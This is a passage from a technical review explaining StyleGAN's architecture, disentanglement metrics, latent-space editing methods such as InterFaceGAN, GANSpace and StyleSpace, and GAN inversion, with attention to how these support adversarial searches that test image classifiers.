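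To measure quality, Karras and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which most papers on image generators report. A pretrained classifier, Inception, converts real and generated images into feature vectors. With means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the two sets of vectors,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

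A lower score is better, and 0 means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. On FFHQ, a well-tuned traditional generator scored 5.25 and the finished StyleGAN scored 4.40.

### Why a style controls only one convolution

The operation that applies a style is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Karras and colleagues borrowed from research on transferring the style of one picture to another. For the feature map $x_i$ and the style $y = (y_s, y_b)$,

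$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i},$$

where $\mu(x_i)$ and $\sigma(x_i)$ are the mean and standard deviation of that map over all positions in that one image.

Suppose a map has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the style gives it a scale of 4 and a bias of 1. A position with the value 5 is one standard deviation above the mean, so its new value is 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. If an earlier layer had made the whole map ten times stronger, the mean would be 30, the standard deviation 20 and the value at that position 50. The position would still be one standard deviation above the mean, so its new value would still be 5.

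AdaIN's normalisation erases each feature map's previous strength, and the style then sets a new one, which determines how much the map counts in the next convolution. The next AdaIN replaces that strength, so each style controls only one convolution.

Normalisation preserves the spatial pattern. If a coarse style strengthens the maps for a head turned to the left, the next convolution produces a layout with that pose, and the finer layers fill it in. But the coarse style cannot directly make the fine layers' colour maps stronger or weaker, because each fine layer normalises its own maps.

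### Noise inputs

A photograph of a face contains many details whose exact placement doesn't matter, such as individual hairs, freckles and pores. A traditional generator has to produce this randomness from its one input, which uses up capacity and often leaves visible repeating patterns. StyleGAN instead adds a new single-channel image of Gaussian noise in each layer, scaled by a learned factor for each feature map.

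Pose and identity don't depend on the noise because its value at each pixel is independent of its value at every other pixel. If the generator used it to set the pose, different parts of the face would turn in different directions, and the discriminator would penalise the result. A style applies the same scale and bias across a whole feature map, so it can change the pose or lighting consistently. The effect of each noise image also stays at its own scale. Karras and colleagues suggest this is because every layer gets fresh noise, so the generator doesn't need to derive random detail from an earlier layer.

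They checked this by generating the same face with 100 different sets of noise. The noise changed the hair, the outline of the head, parts of the background and the reflections in the eyes, but not the identity or pose. Without noise, the faces looked flat and painted. Noise in the coarse layers alone produced large curls of hair, and noise in the fine layers alone produced small curls and skin pores. The separation was less clean for other subjects. In a generator trained on cats, the noise also moved the paws.

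These results apply to noise drawn at random. The 18 noise images contain 2,796,192 numbers, almost as many as the finished picture, so a program that can choose them freely has a great deal of control over the result. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, which introduced StyleGAN2, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) optimised the noise images along with $w$ to reproduce a given picture. Parts of the picture appeared in the noise images unless a penalty kept the noise statistically random. An adversarial search that adjusts the noise could exploit the same freedom, but would lose much of the advantage of searching a small space.

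### Style mixing

Since each layer has its own style, different layers can take their styles from different codes. Karras and colleagues generated pairs of faces, A and B, and copied some of B's styles into A:

| Styles copied from B | Layers | What the new face takes from B |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse, 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 | 4 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, eyeglasses |
| Middle, 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | 4 | Smaller facial features, hair style, whether the eyes are open |
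| Fine, 64 × 64 to 1024 × 1024 | 10 | Mainly the colour scheme and fine texture |

In a generator trained on bedrooms, the coarse styles set the camera viewpoint, the middle styles selected the furniture, and the fine styles changed colours and materials. The groups separate factors by size, but each still contains several. For faces, for example, the coarse styles include both pose and eyeglasses.

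To make mixing work better, Karras and colleagues used mixing regularisation. For a chosen share of the training images, the program draws two codes and computes $w_1$ and $w_2$. The first controls the layers before a randomly chosen crossover point, and the second controls the rest. The network then can't rely on neighbouring layers having related styles. After training, they mixed up to four codes at random crossover points and measured the FID on FFHQ:

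| Codes mixed after training | Mixing in 0% of training images | In 50% | In 90% | In 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.40 | 4.83 |
| Two | 8.22 | 6.10 | 5.11 | 5.17 |
| Three | 12.88 | 8.71 | 6.88 | 6.63 |
| Four | 17.41 | 11.61 | 9.03 | 8.40 |

When an image mixes four codes, regularisation at 90% lowers the FID from 17.41 to 9.03, and it does not worsen the FID of images made from a single code. But 9.03 is still about twice the single-code FID of 4.40, so mixed images remain less realistic than ordinary ones. This affects searches in W+, the space in which every layer gets its own $w$. W+ has 18 × 512 = 9,216 coordinates for this generator, and most of its points combine vectors that never occurred together in training.

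### Why W can be less entangled than Z

Karras and colleagues use two factors, masculinity and hair length, to explain the purpose of the mapping network. Suppose the training photographs contain no men with long hair. If one coordinate of $z$ controlled masculinity and another controlled hair length, some random draws would be high in both, because the coordinates are independent. The generator would produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would learn to reject them. The generator therefore has to distort the relation between $z$ and the two factors so that no $z$ gives the missing combination. Moving along a straight line in Z then changes both factors at once.

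W doesn't have this problem, because its vectors don't have to follow a fixed distribution. The mapping network can leave the corner for long-haired men empty and keep the two factors on straight, separate directions. Karras and colleagues expect training to push W towards this arrangement because they think a realistic image should be easier to generate from a disentangled code. This assumes that the synthesis network has an inductive bias towards disentangled codes, and only measurements can confirm that it does.

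In photographs, factors are usually correlated, and W can reproduce the correlation. The small controlled datasets that researchers use to study disentanglement don't reveal this problem because they contain every combination of factors equally often. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) confirmed that W is more disentangled than Z but found that it sometimes encodes two correlated attributes together as one style.

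### Perceptual path length and linear separability

The metrics available in 2018 needed an encoder, which a GAN doesn't have, so Karras and colleagues designed two that work without one. Perceptual path length measures how much the image changes along a path between two random codes. If the factors lie along straight directions, the image should change smoothly. In an entangled space, features that neither endpoint has may appear halfway. For W the definition is

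$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\Big(g(\mathrm{lerp}(w_1, w_2; t)),\; g(\mathrm{lerp}(w_1, w_2; t + \epsilon))\Big)\right],$$

where $w_1 = f(z_1)$, $w_2 = f(z_2)$ and $\mathrm{lerp}(w_1, w_2; t) = w_1 + t(w_2 - w_1)$. The distance $d$ compares two images through the features of a classifier, weighted to agree with human judgments of similarity. It grows with the square of the change, hence the division by $\epsilon^2$. The step $\epsilon$ is $10^{-4}$, $t$ is random between 0 and 1, and the average runs over 100,000 samples. For Z, the path follows an arc instead of a straight line:

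$$l_Z = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\Big(G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t)),\; G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t + \epsilon))\Big)\right].$$

Here $G$ is the whole generator, from $z$ to the image, and slerp stands for spherical interpolation.

Linear separability tests whether a flat boundary divides the codes by attribute. Karras and colleagues trained 40 classifiers on labelled photographs of celebrities, one for each attribute, such as male or female. For each attribute they generated 200,000 images, classified them and kept the more confident half. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds a hyperplane that separates the codes of the two groups. If $X_i$ is the side of the hyperplane on which a code falls and $Y_i$ is the classifier's label, the score is

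$$\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i \mid X_i)\right).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y_i \mid X_i)$ is zero when the side of the hyperplane determines the label, so a perfect score is 1. For both metrics, lower is better:

| Generator | Space | Path length, whole path | Path length, endpoints only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional plus mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
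| Traditional plus mapping network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| StyleGAN | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

The endpoint column measures only the start and end of each path. In W, this value is lower than the value for the full path, which fits Karras and colleagues' expectation that a straight line between two vectors can cross regions the mapping network never reaches, where the generator produces poor images. A search that moves through W in straight steps can end up in the same regions.

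Only the traditional generator with a mapping network allows Z and W to be compared within one network. W does far better there, but partly because adding the mapping network made Z much worse. In StyleGAN, W seems to explain only part of the reduction in path length. A style-based generator without a mapping network already reaches 283.5, so most of the drop from 412.0 to 234.0 comes from other changes. Noise inputs seem to matter a lot, since an earlier version with W but no noise inputs scored 446.2. The mapping network has a larger effect on separability, which improves from 9.88 to 3.79.

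Neither metric measures whether a single coordinate of $W$ controls a single factor. If we rotate every $w$ and the generator undoes the rotation, straight lines remain straight and hyperplanes remain hyperplanes, so both scores stay the same. The metrics therefore don't detect the ambiguity in the 45-degree example. Separability also tests one attribute at a time, so two attributes that share a direction can both score well.

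DCI disentanglement does evaluate single coordinates. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues, 2022) computed it for StyleGAN2, using attribute classifier outputs in place of true factor values. Z scored 0.31, W scored 0.54, and S, the space of style values, scored 0.75. These scores support the claim that W is less entangled than Z and suggest that individual style values make better controls than coordinates of W.

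### Truncation

Photographs of rare kinds give a generator little to learn from, and the images it produces from the corresponding codes tend to be poor. The truncation trick avoids those codes by moving every $w$ towards the average:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w}), \qquad \bar{w} = \mathbb{E}_z[f(z)], \qquad \psi < 1.$$

With $\psi = 0.7$, each coordinate keeps 70% of its deviation and 49% of its variance. With $\psi = 0$, every code gives the same average face. Negative values give an "anti-face", which reverses attributes such as age, glasses, hair length and often gender. As $\psi$ falls from 1, average quality improves but the images vary less. Truncation can also be limited to some layers. For their sample pictures, Karras and colleagues truncated only the styles from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32, so the fine detail was not affected. They computed all their FIDs without truncation.

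A search can limit its distance from $\bar{w}$ for the same reason, but it then misses the unusual faces on which a classifier may be weakest. Even without truncation, StyleGAN2 doesn't cover all of its training data. On FFHQ, it has a recall of 0.49, which estimates the share of training photographs that the generator can produce. Its precision, which estimates the share of generated images that resemble the training photographs, is 0.69.

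### StyleGAN2

Most images from the first StyleGAN contain a small blob that looks like a drop of water. Karras and colleagues traced it to AdaIN, which normalises each feature map separately and so destroys information about the maps' relative strengths. They suspect the generator compensates by creating a strong spike in one spot. The spike dominates the map's standard deviation and so determines how strong the rest of the map is after normalisation. When they removed the normalisation, the blobs disappeared.

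But removing it altogether would also have removed the control over separate scales, since a style can amplify a map by a factor of ten or more. StyleGAN2 therefore normalises the weights of the convolution instead of the maps. If $s_i$ is the style's scale for input map $i$, and $\omega_{ijk}$ is the weight from input map $i$ to output map $j$ at position $k$ of the convolution, then

$$\omega'_{ijk} = s_i\,\omega_{ijk}, \qquad \omega''_{ijk} = \frac{\omega'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (\omega'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}},$$

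where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an output map draws on two input maps with weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the style multiplies the first by 10. The weights become 6 and 0.8, and after division by their combined length, 6.05, they are 0.99 and 0.13. The first map now dominates, but the output is no stronger than before. This holds exactly only if the inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, so StyleGAN2 confines its styles less strictly than AdaIN does. Its styles also contain only scales, because the biases proved unnecessary.

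The second change was path length regularisation, a training penalty that makes steps of equal size in W change the image by equal amounts. With $J_w = \partial g / \partial w$, the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to $w$, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\,y}\left(\|J_w^\top y\|_2 - a\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is an image of Gaussian noise and $a$ is a running average of the lengths $\|J_w^\top y\|_2$. Karras and colleagues show that when W has many dimensions, the penalty is smallest if the columns of $J_w$ are at right angles and equally long. Adding it cut the path length on FFHQ from 158.0 to 122.5 and left the FID almost unchanged. (These values are for whole images and aren't comparable with the earlier ones, which are for cropped faces.) On photographs of cars it cut the path length from 981.6 to 651.2 but raised the FID from 2.83 to 3.43. With all its changes, including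 larger networks, StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 2.84 on FFHQ, compared with 4.40 for StyleGAN.

The right angles resemble the functional orthogonality that Simon and colleagues use to identify factors. But right angles alone rule out a rotated code only when the factors change the image by different amounts, and path length regularisation pushes those amounts to be equal. Rotating $w$ leaves $\|J_w^\top y\|_2$ unchanged, so the penalty makes W smoother without favouring any axes. The penalty also made generated images much easier to trace back to their codes, which helps with inversion.

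Path length also revealed a weakness of FID. Karras and colleagues compared two cat generators that had the same FID, 8.53, but path lengths of 924 and 387. The one with the shorter path length produced cat-shaped animals more often. The researchers think FID missed this difference because the classifier behind it relies more on texture than on shape. For an adversarial search, a good FID is therefore weak evidence that people will recognise the object in the image.

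### StyleGAN3 and StyleGAN-XL

In animations made with StyleGAN2, fine detail such as hair sticks to fixed pixel positions while the head moves. Karras, Aittala and colleagues found in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) that the network was getting information about absolute position from the image borders, the noise inputs and aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a grid is too coarse for the detail in it. StyleGAN3 replaces the learned 4 × 4 constant with smooth waves that the first style can shift and rotate, and it filters the signal in every layer. It also drops the noise inputs, mixing regularisation and path length regularisation. The researchers measured how closely the image produced from a shifted input matches a shifted copy of the original image. Putting the noise inputs back cut this score from 63.0 to 24.5 decibels.

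StyleGAN3 has 14 layers at any output resolution. The maximum fineness of detail rises gradually from layer to layer, so the layers still run from coarse to fine but no longer come in pairs at each resolution. A search designed for StyleGAN's coarse, middle and fine groups therefore can't reuse the same layer numbers. Alaluf and colleagues found that the first two style inputs largely determine the position and rotation of the face, but changing only the second also altered the face shape and the eyes. For aligned faces, W had a DCI disentanglement of 0.47, down from 0.54 in StyleGAN2, while S rose from 0.75 to 0.89. When Alaluf and colleagues gave each layer its own random $w$, the images looked unnatural. Karras and colleagues had reported that StyleGAN3's styles mix quite reliably without regularisation, but using a separate code for every layer is a more demanding test than combining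 a few.

All these generators work best on images of a single kind of subject. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 49.20 at 256 × 256 pixels. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) lowered this to 2.30 with *StyleGAN-XL*, beating the best diffusion model in their comparison, which scored 3.94. They started from StyleGAN3, used up to 39 layers and gave the mapping network a class label as well as $z$. They also cut $z$ from 512 numbers to 64, because estimates put the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet at only about 40, but kept 512 for $w$. Path length regularisation made training unstable unless they delayed it until the network had seen 200,000 images.

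Several of StyleGAN's useful properties are weaker in StyleGAN-XL. Truncation did not raise its precision, and edits through W were noticeably harder than in StyleGAN2, though edits through S tended to work better. Style mixing can combine two classes into hybrids whose true class is unclear. Sauer and colleagues trained the generator to produce images that a pretrained classifier assigns to the intended class, which may make it less likely to produce images that classifiers get wrong.

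### GANs in 2025 and 2026

StyleGAN-XL later lost its lead. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion-based methods as dominant in image generation since 2020. In their survey *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that GANs are no longer the leading approach, especially for following text prompts, but they see a continuing role for GANs where one-step speed and fine control through the latent code matter most.

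The speed advantage of GANs has shrunk. A GAN needs one pass through the network, while early diffusion models needed hundreds, but newer models from other families also need only one. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports an FID of 1.61 with 87 billion arithmetic operations, while StyleGAN-XL uses 1,574 billion to reach 2.30. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29, slightly better than the 1.38 of a multi-step model in *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for High-Quality Image Generation* (2026).

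Research on GANs continues. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reached 2.18 on the same benchmark. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025), which combines adversarial training with flow models (relatives of diffusion models), reached 1.94 in one pass with a 112-layer network. GANs are also still used where data are scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses a GAN to generate embryo images.

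That GAN, R3GAN, has no W and no separate styles for coarse and fine layers, which are the features that matter for a latent search. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) started with StyleGAN2 and removed the mapping network, the styles, the noise inputs and both kinds of regularisation. On faces at 256 × 256 pixels, this raised the FID from 7.5 to 12.5 in short training runs. A new loss and a modern network design then lowered it to 7.0. The fully trained model scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, so good image quality evidently doesn't depend on the removed parts.

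## Finding single controls and encoding real photographs

StyleGAN's coarse styles set pose, face shape and eyeglasses together, so a search that changes them can't show which of the three fooled a classifier. Researchers have found finer controls in trained generators without retraining them. InterFaceGAN uses labels to find one direction in latent space for each attribute. GANSpace finds directions without labels, from how the codes vary, and StyleSpace identifies single style values. All three methods edit codes, so applying them to a real photograph first requires inversion, the search for a code from which the generator reproduces that photograph.

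### InterFaceGAN

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* introduced InterFaceGAN, which assumes that a flat boundary in latent space separates, for example, faces with glasses from faces without. The method needs a classifier that can score each attribute. The researchers trained a network on labelled celebrity photographs to score smile, age, gender and eyeglasses and to locate facial landmarks, from which they computed pose. They then generated 500,000 faces and scored them all. For each attribute they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and fitted a linear support vector machine to 70% of those codes. This gives a unit vector $n$ perpendicular to the boundary, and an edit moves the code along it:

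$$z' = z + \alpha n.$$

A positive $\alpha$ adds the attribute and a negative one removes it.

The main tests used Progressive GAN, a generator that predates StyleGAN. On held-out faces with clear-cut scores, the boundaries matched the scoring network's labels between 95.6% (eyeglasses) and 100% (pose) of the time. On 480,000 random faces, which include ambiguous ones, agreement fell to between 75.3% (age) and 90.3% (pose). When the researchers moved codes more than five units from a boundary, the resulting face no longer looked like the same person. Because $z$ is Gaussian, fewer than one random code in a million lies that far from a given boundary.

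Two attributes can also share a direction. The unit vectors for age and eyeglasses had a dot product of 0.38, so a step of length 1 towards glasses also moved the code 0.38 towards old age. If $n_1$ is the direction to use and $n_2$ the one to leave alone, projection removes the overlap:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\, n_2.$$

The dot product of $n_1'$ with $n_2$ is zero. A step along $n_1'$ still moves the code $1 - 0.38^2 = 0.86$ towards glasses, so the edit loses little strength. To protect several attributes, the method subtracts the projection onto the space that their directions span. In the paper's examples, this added glasses to a face without changing its age or gender.

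The overlap seems to come from the training photographs. If each attribute's score is linear in $z$, the correlation between two scores across random faces should equal the dot product of their directions. The measured correlations were close to this prediction. They were 0.35 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.47 for gender and eyeglasses, whose directions had a dot product of 0.52. Older men wear glasses more often than other people in the training set, and the generator had learned this pattern.

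Projection didn't help in StyleGAN's W space. Moving a code towards old age also added glasses to the face, but the age direction was already almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so projection had almost nothing to subtract. The researchers concluded that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that included glasses. Edits in Z also added glasses, and without projection they looked worse than edits in W, but projection fixed them. A dot product near zero in W is therefore weak evidence that two directions control separate attributes. If an edit along the age direction fools a classifier, the glasses may be responsible.

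### GANSpace

InterFaceGAN can only find attributes for which someone has a classifier. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, avoided labels by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. They draw many random codes $z$, run them through the mapping network and apply PCA to the resulting vectors in W. The result is a matrix $V$ whose 512 columns are directions in order of variance, and an edit is

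$$w' = w + Vx,$$

where each entry of $x$ works as a slider. PCA would find nothing useful in Z, because a standard Gaussian has the same variance in every direction. For BigGAN, a generator without a W, Härkönen and colleagues apply PCA to the feature maps of an early layer and use linear regression to find the matching directions in Z. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) suggests that such edits can also add variety to generated data.

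The ordering of the components was informative. In every generator they examined, only about the first 20 components changed viewpoint or large-scale geometry, and in StyleGAN2 the first 100 were enough to describe the image's overall appearance. In one test on cat images, they fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat and the background changed. When they instead fixed the coordinates along eight random directions, almost everything changed.

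But a direction of high variance can mix several factors. In the face generator, the second component turned the head and changed the apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues reduced such mixtures by applying a component to only some layers. When applied to just the first three layers, the second component turned the head with little other change. Another component changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, but changed only the lighting when they left out the first five layers. Someone has to find these combinations of components and layers by moving sliders and looking at the pictures, and then name them.

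Some edits still changed several attributes at once, even when restricted to particular layers. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, and making it more of a family car moved it to woods or city streets, probably because advertisements show cars that way. In an adversarial search, a classifier that fails on the sporty version may therefore be reacting to the road. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Other edits had no effect on certain faces. For example, the edit for wrinkles did not work on a child.

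### StyleSpace

In W, every coordinate feeds into the styles of every layer. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) instead uses S, the space one step after W, where each number scales a single feature map. For StyleGAN2 at 1024 × 1024 pixels, S has 9,088 numbers. Of these, 6,048 act on the feature maps inside the network, and 3,040 act in the layers that convert feature maps to colours.

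To compare the spaces, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with 40 attribute classifiers and kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. They computed DCI disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, each of which has a maximum of 1. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate, and informativeness measures how accurately a model can predict the attributes from the code.

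| Images | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code for all layers | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| One code for all layers | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| One code for all layers | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| A random code for each layer | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| A random code for each layer | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The last two rows come from a separate set of images, which looked less natural and covered only 25 attributes, so they can't be compared with the first three. W and S are almost equally informative, as expected, because the styles are an affine function of $w$. The advantage of S is that its individual axes match single attributes more closely. But changing only one style value usually gives a combination that no single $w$ could produce, so these edits push the generator outside its normal range of styles.

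Wu and colleagues found useful channels (single style values) in two ways. The first starts from a region of the picture, such as the hair. For each of 1,000 faces, they computed how strongly each channel affects each part of the image and compared the most affected area with a segmentation of the face. They kept a channel if the same region was the best match in most of the faces and the next most common region was the best match at most half as often. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels met this test, mostly channels for clothes (34.9%) and hair (21%). For each region, the researchers judged that between four and ten of the ten most localised channels controlled something meaningful. The ear, for example, had separate channels for its visibility, its shape and an earring.

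The second way starts from 10 to 30 pictures that show the wanted attribute, where InterFaceGAN needs about 10,000 with it and 10,000 without. For each channel $u$, let $\mu_u$ be the average distance of the examples from the population mean, in standard deviations of the population, and $\sigma_u$ the spread of those distances. The channel's relevance is

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}.$$

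If grey-haired faces average 3 on one channel with a spread of 0.5, its relevance is 6, while a channel on which they average 1 with a spread of 1 has a relevance of 1. Tests with 1,000 examples per attribute found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes, and for 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel was a controlling one. With 20 examples and a search limited to channels active in the relevant part of the face, the top five channels included a controlling one more than 92% of the time for the three attributes tested.

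None of the other ten attributes, which include youth, chubbiness and high cheekbones, had a single controlling channel. Age therefore remains a problem in S, though a different one from that in W, where changing age also adds glasses.

Wu and colleagues also compared the three methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick. They applied edits of equal strength and measured how much the classifier scores for all other attributes changed. The StyleSpace edits changed these scores least for all three attributes at every strength. InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles and its lipstick edit sometimes changed the person's identity, while GANSpace's grey-hair edit aged the face. The comparison favours StyleSpace somewhat, since it includes only attributes for which StyleSpace has a control. It also relies on classifiers, which may confuse attributes that often occur together.

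### Inversion

One way to invert a photograph $x$ is optimisation. A program starts from some code, generates the image, and adjusts the code by gradient descent to reduce

$$\|g(w) - x\| + L_{\text{percep}}(g(w), x).$$

The first term compares the two images' pixels, and the second, a perceptual loss, compares the features that a pretrained classifier computes for them, as perceptual path length does. The perceptual term is a better measure of whether the eyes and hair look right. This optimisation reproduces photographs closely, but must be run from scratch for each one.

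The alternative is to train an encoder, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a code. Training uses similar losses, averaged over many images, and afterwards each photograph needs only one pass through the network. Encoders usually reproduce the photograph less closely than optimisation does. But Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that encoders' codes are easier to edit, because they vary smoothly and stay in a compact region, while optimisation can end up anywhere in the latent space. Hybrid methods start a short optimisation from an encoder's output.

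### Fidelity and editability in W+

Many photographs have no good match in W, even when they show the kind of subject the generator was trained on, so inversion usually takes place in the larger space W+. Tov and colleagues point out that in W+ the layers can receive different vectors, and each vector can lie outside the set that the mapping network produces. This flexibility helps to match the photograph, but it also leads to codes unlike those the generator received in training. We therefore can't assume that a direction found in W will have the same effect so far from it.

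Wu and colleagues saw this when they ran the same optimisation in three spaces. S gave the closest reconstructions, followed by W+ and then W, but the order was reversed for how natural the edited images looked. Free optimisation in S therefore gave the worst edits, even though S had the best disentanglement scores. To fix this, they trained an encoder to map images into S and then ran only 50 optimisation steps instead of a few thousand.

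Tov and colleagues measured the trade by comparing two encoders into W+. One was trained only to reproduce the photograph. The other, called e4e, outputs a base vector $w$ and an offset for each later layer:

$$(w,\; w + \Delta_1,\; \dots,\; w + \Delta_{17}).$$

A penalty on the lengths of the offsets keeps the 18 vectors similar. A small discriminator, trained to distinguish the encoder's vectors from real outputs of the mapping network, pushes each vector towards W. Training starts with all offsets at zero and allows them to change one at a time, from coarse to fine.

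The measures worked as intended. For photographs of faces, the average distance between a code and a copy with all its vectors set to their mean fell from 324.76 to 20.18. In a second test, the researchers generated images from known vectors in W and encoded them again. The unconstrained encoder's answers were on average 364.51 away from the original, and e4e's were 57.67 away. They then asked 87 people which encoder's images looked more realistic, before and after editing:

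| Subject | Perceptual error, unconstrained | Perceptual error, e4e | Chose e4e's reconstruction | Chose e4e's edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 56.33% | 85.67% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 74.33% | 81.67% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 93.50% | 86.50% |

For faces, the two encoders' reconstructions looked almost equally realistic, and differences in realism appeared mainly after editing. For horses, even the unedited reconstructions from the unconstrained encoder looked wrong to most people, although they matched the photographs more closely than e4e's did. For cars, e4e's perceptual error was no higher than the unconstrained encoder's.

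FID, an automatic score where lower is better, favoured the encoder that people rejected. For edited faces, it was 62.46 for the unconstrained encoder and 81.08 for e4e. Tov and colleagues explain that FID also penalises harmless differences. An encoder that gave every man a realistic beard would get a worse FID, though each image would look fine. Another test involved editing a code, generating the image, encoding it again and undoing the edit. On faces, the final code was a distance of 54.67 from the original with the unconstrained encoder and 22.32 with e4e. Equal distances in code space may not look equally large, so the human judgments are the stronger evidence.

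### The encoder of Gowal and colleagues

In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) train classifiers by keeping a photograph's coarse styles and replacing its fine ones. Several codes can produce the same image, but not all of them still work after the fine styles are replaced. What they call an encoder is an optimisation procedure. With $g$ for the synthesis network, $f$ for the mapping network and $\hat{w}$ for the code, it runs as follows.

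1. Set $\hat{w}$ to the average of many random vectors in W, with a copy for each of the 18 layers.
2. Repeat the remaining steps a fixed number of times (2,000 in the published code).
3. Generate the current image, $\hat{x} = g(\hat{w})$.
4. Run $\hat{x}$ through VGG-16, a pretrained classifier, and record its activations $\phi_i(\hat{x})$ at three depths.
5. Record the activations $\phi_i(x)$ for the photograph in the same way.
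6. Draw a random $z$ and generate a mixed image from the coarse vectors of $\hat{w}$ and the fine vectors of $f(z)$:
$$x_{\text{mix}} = g(\hat{w}_{\text{coarse}},\, f(z)_{\text{fine}}).$$
Record its activations too.
7. Compute the reconstruction loss:
$$L_{\text{rec}} = \|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \sum_i \|\phi_i(\hat{x}) - \phi_i(x)\|^2.$$
8. Compute the mixing loss:
$$L_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac{1}{5} \sum_i \|\phi_i(x_{\text{mix}}) - \phi_i(x)\|^2.$$
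9. Move $\hat{w}$ a small step against the gradient of $L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{mix}}$. In the code, the step size is 0.05 for the first 1,500 rounds and 0.01 after that.

The mixing loss is the new part. With the reconstruction loss alone, the optimisation could use the fine vectors to correct errors in the shape of the face, and those errors would return when the fine vectors were replaced. In step 6 the fine vectors of $\hat{w}$ have already been replaced, so the gradient of the mixing loss reaches only the coarse vectors, which have to produce a face like the one in the photograph whatever fine styles accompany them. Random colours will rarely match the photograph, so this loss can't reach zero. It has no pixel term and a weight of only one fifth, which limits the harm to the reconstruction.

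The paper and its code differ in two details. In the text, activations come from the first three blocks of VGG-16, but in the code they come from the first, third and fourth. The fine styles for faces start at 128 × 128 pixels in the text, but the code replaces everything from the ninth layer on, which in StyleGAN is the first layer at 64 × 64. The second difference affects which aspects of the face a search can change.

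### What a classifier makes of reconstructed photographs

A reconstruction that looks accurate to a person can still change a classifier's answer. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* when trying to improve classifiers by averaging each classifier's outputs over a photograph and 31 generated variations of it. They inverted each photograph with an encoder followed by 500 optimisation steps, which took 30 to 45 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, inverting the 30,000 photographs in their face dataset would take 10 to 16 days on one GPU.

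Classifiers tended to be less accurate on the reconstructions than on the original photographs, so Chai and colleagues had to use separate validation data to choose how much weight to give the generated images. For detecting smiles, a mixture of real and generated images worked better than either alone. StyleGAN2 failed to recover some fine textures, ornate backgrounds and unusual poses. It also lost the details that identify a car's make and model, so the team sorted cars into three broad types instead of the dataset's 196 classes.

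An adversarial search that starts from a photograph inherits these errors. If the classifier already gets the reconstruction wrong, the later edit did not cause the mistake, so the fair comparison is between the edited image and the reconstruction rather than the original photograph. Inversion can also correct a classifier's mistakes. When Chai and colleagues attacked the smile classifier with pixel noise, reconstructing the attacked photographs restored much of the lost accuracy, presumably because the inversion did not reproduce the noise.

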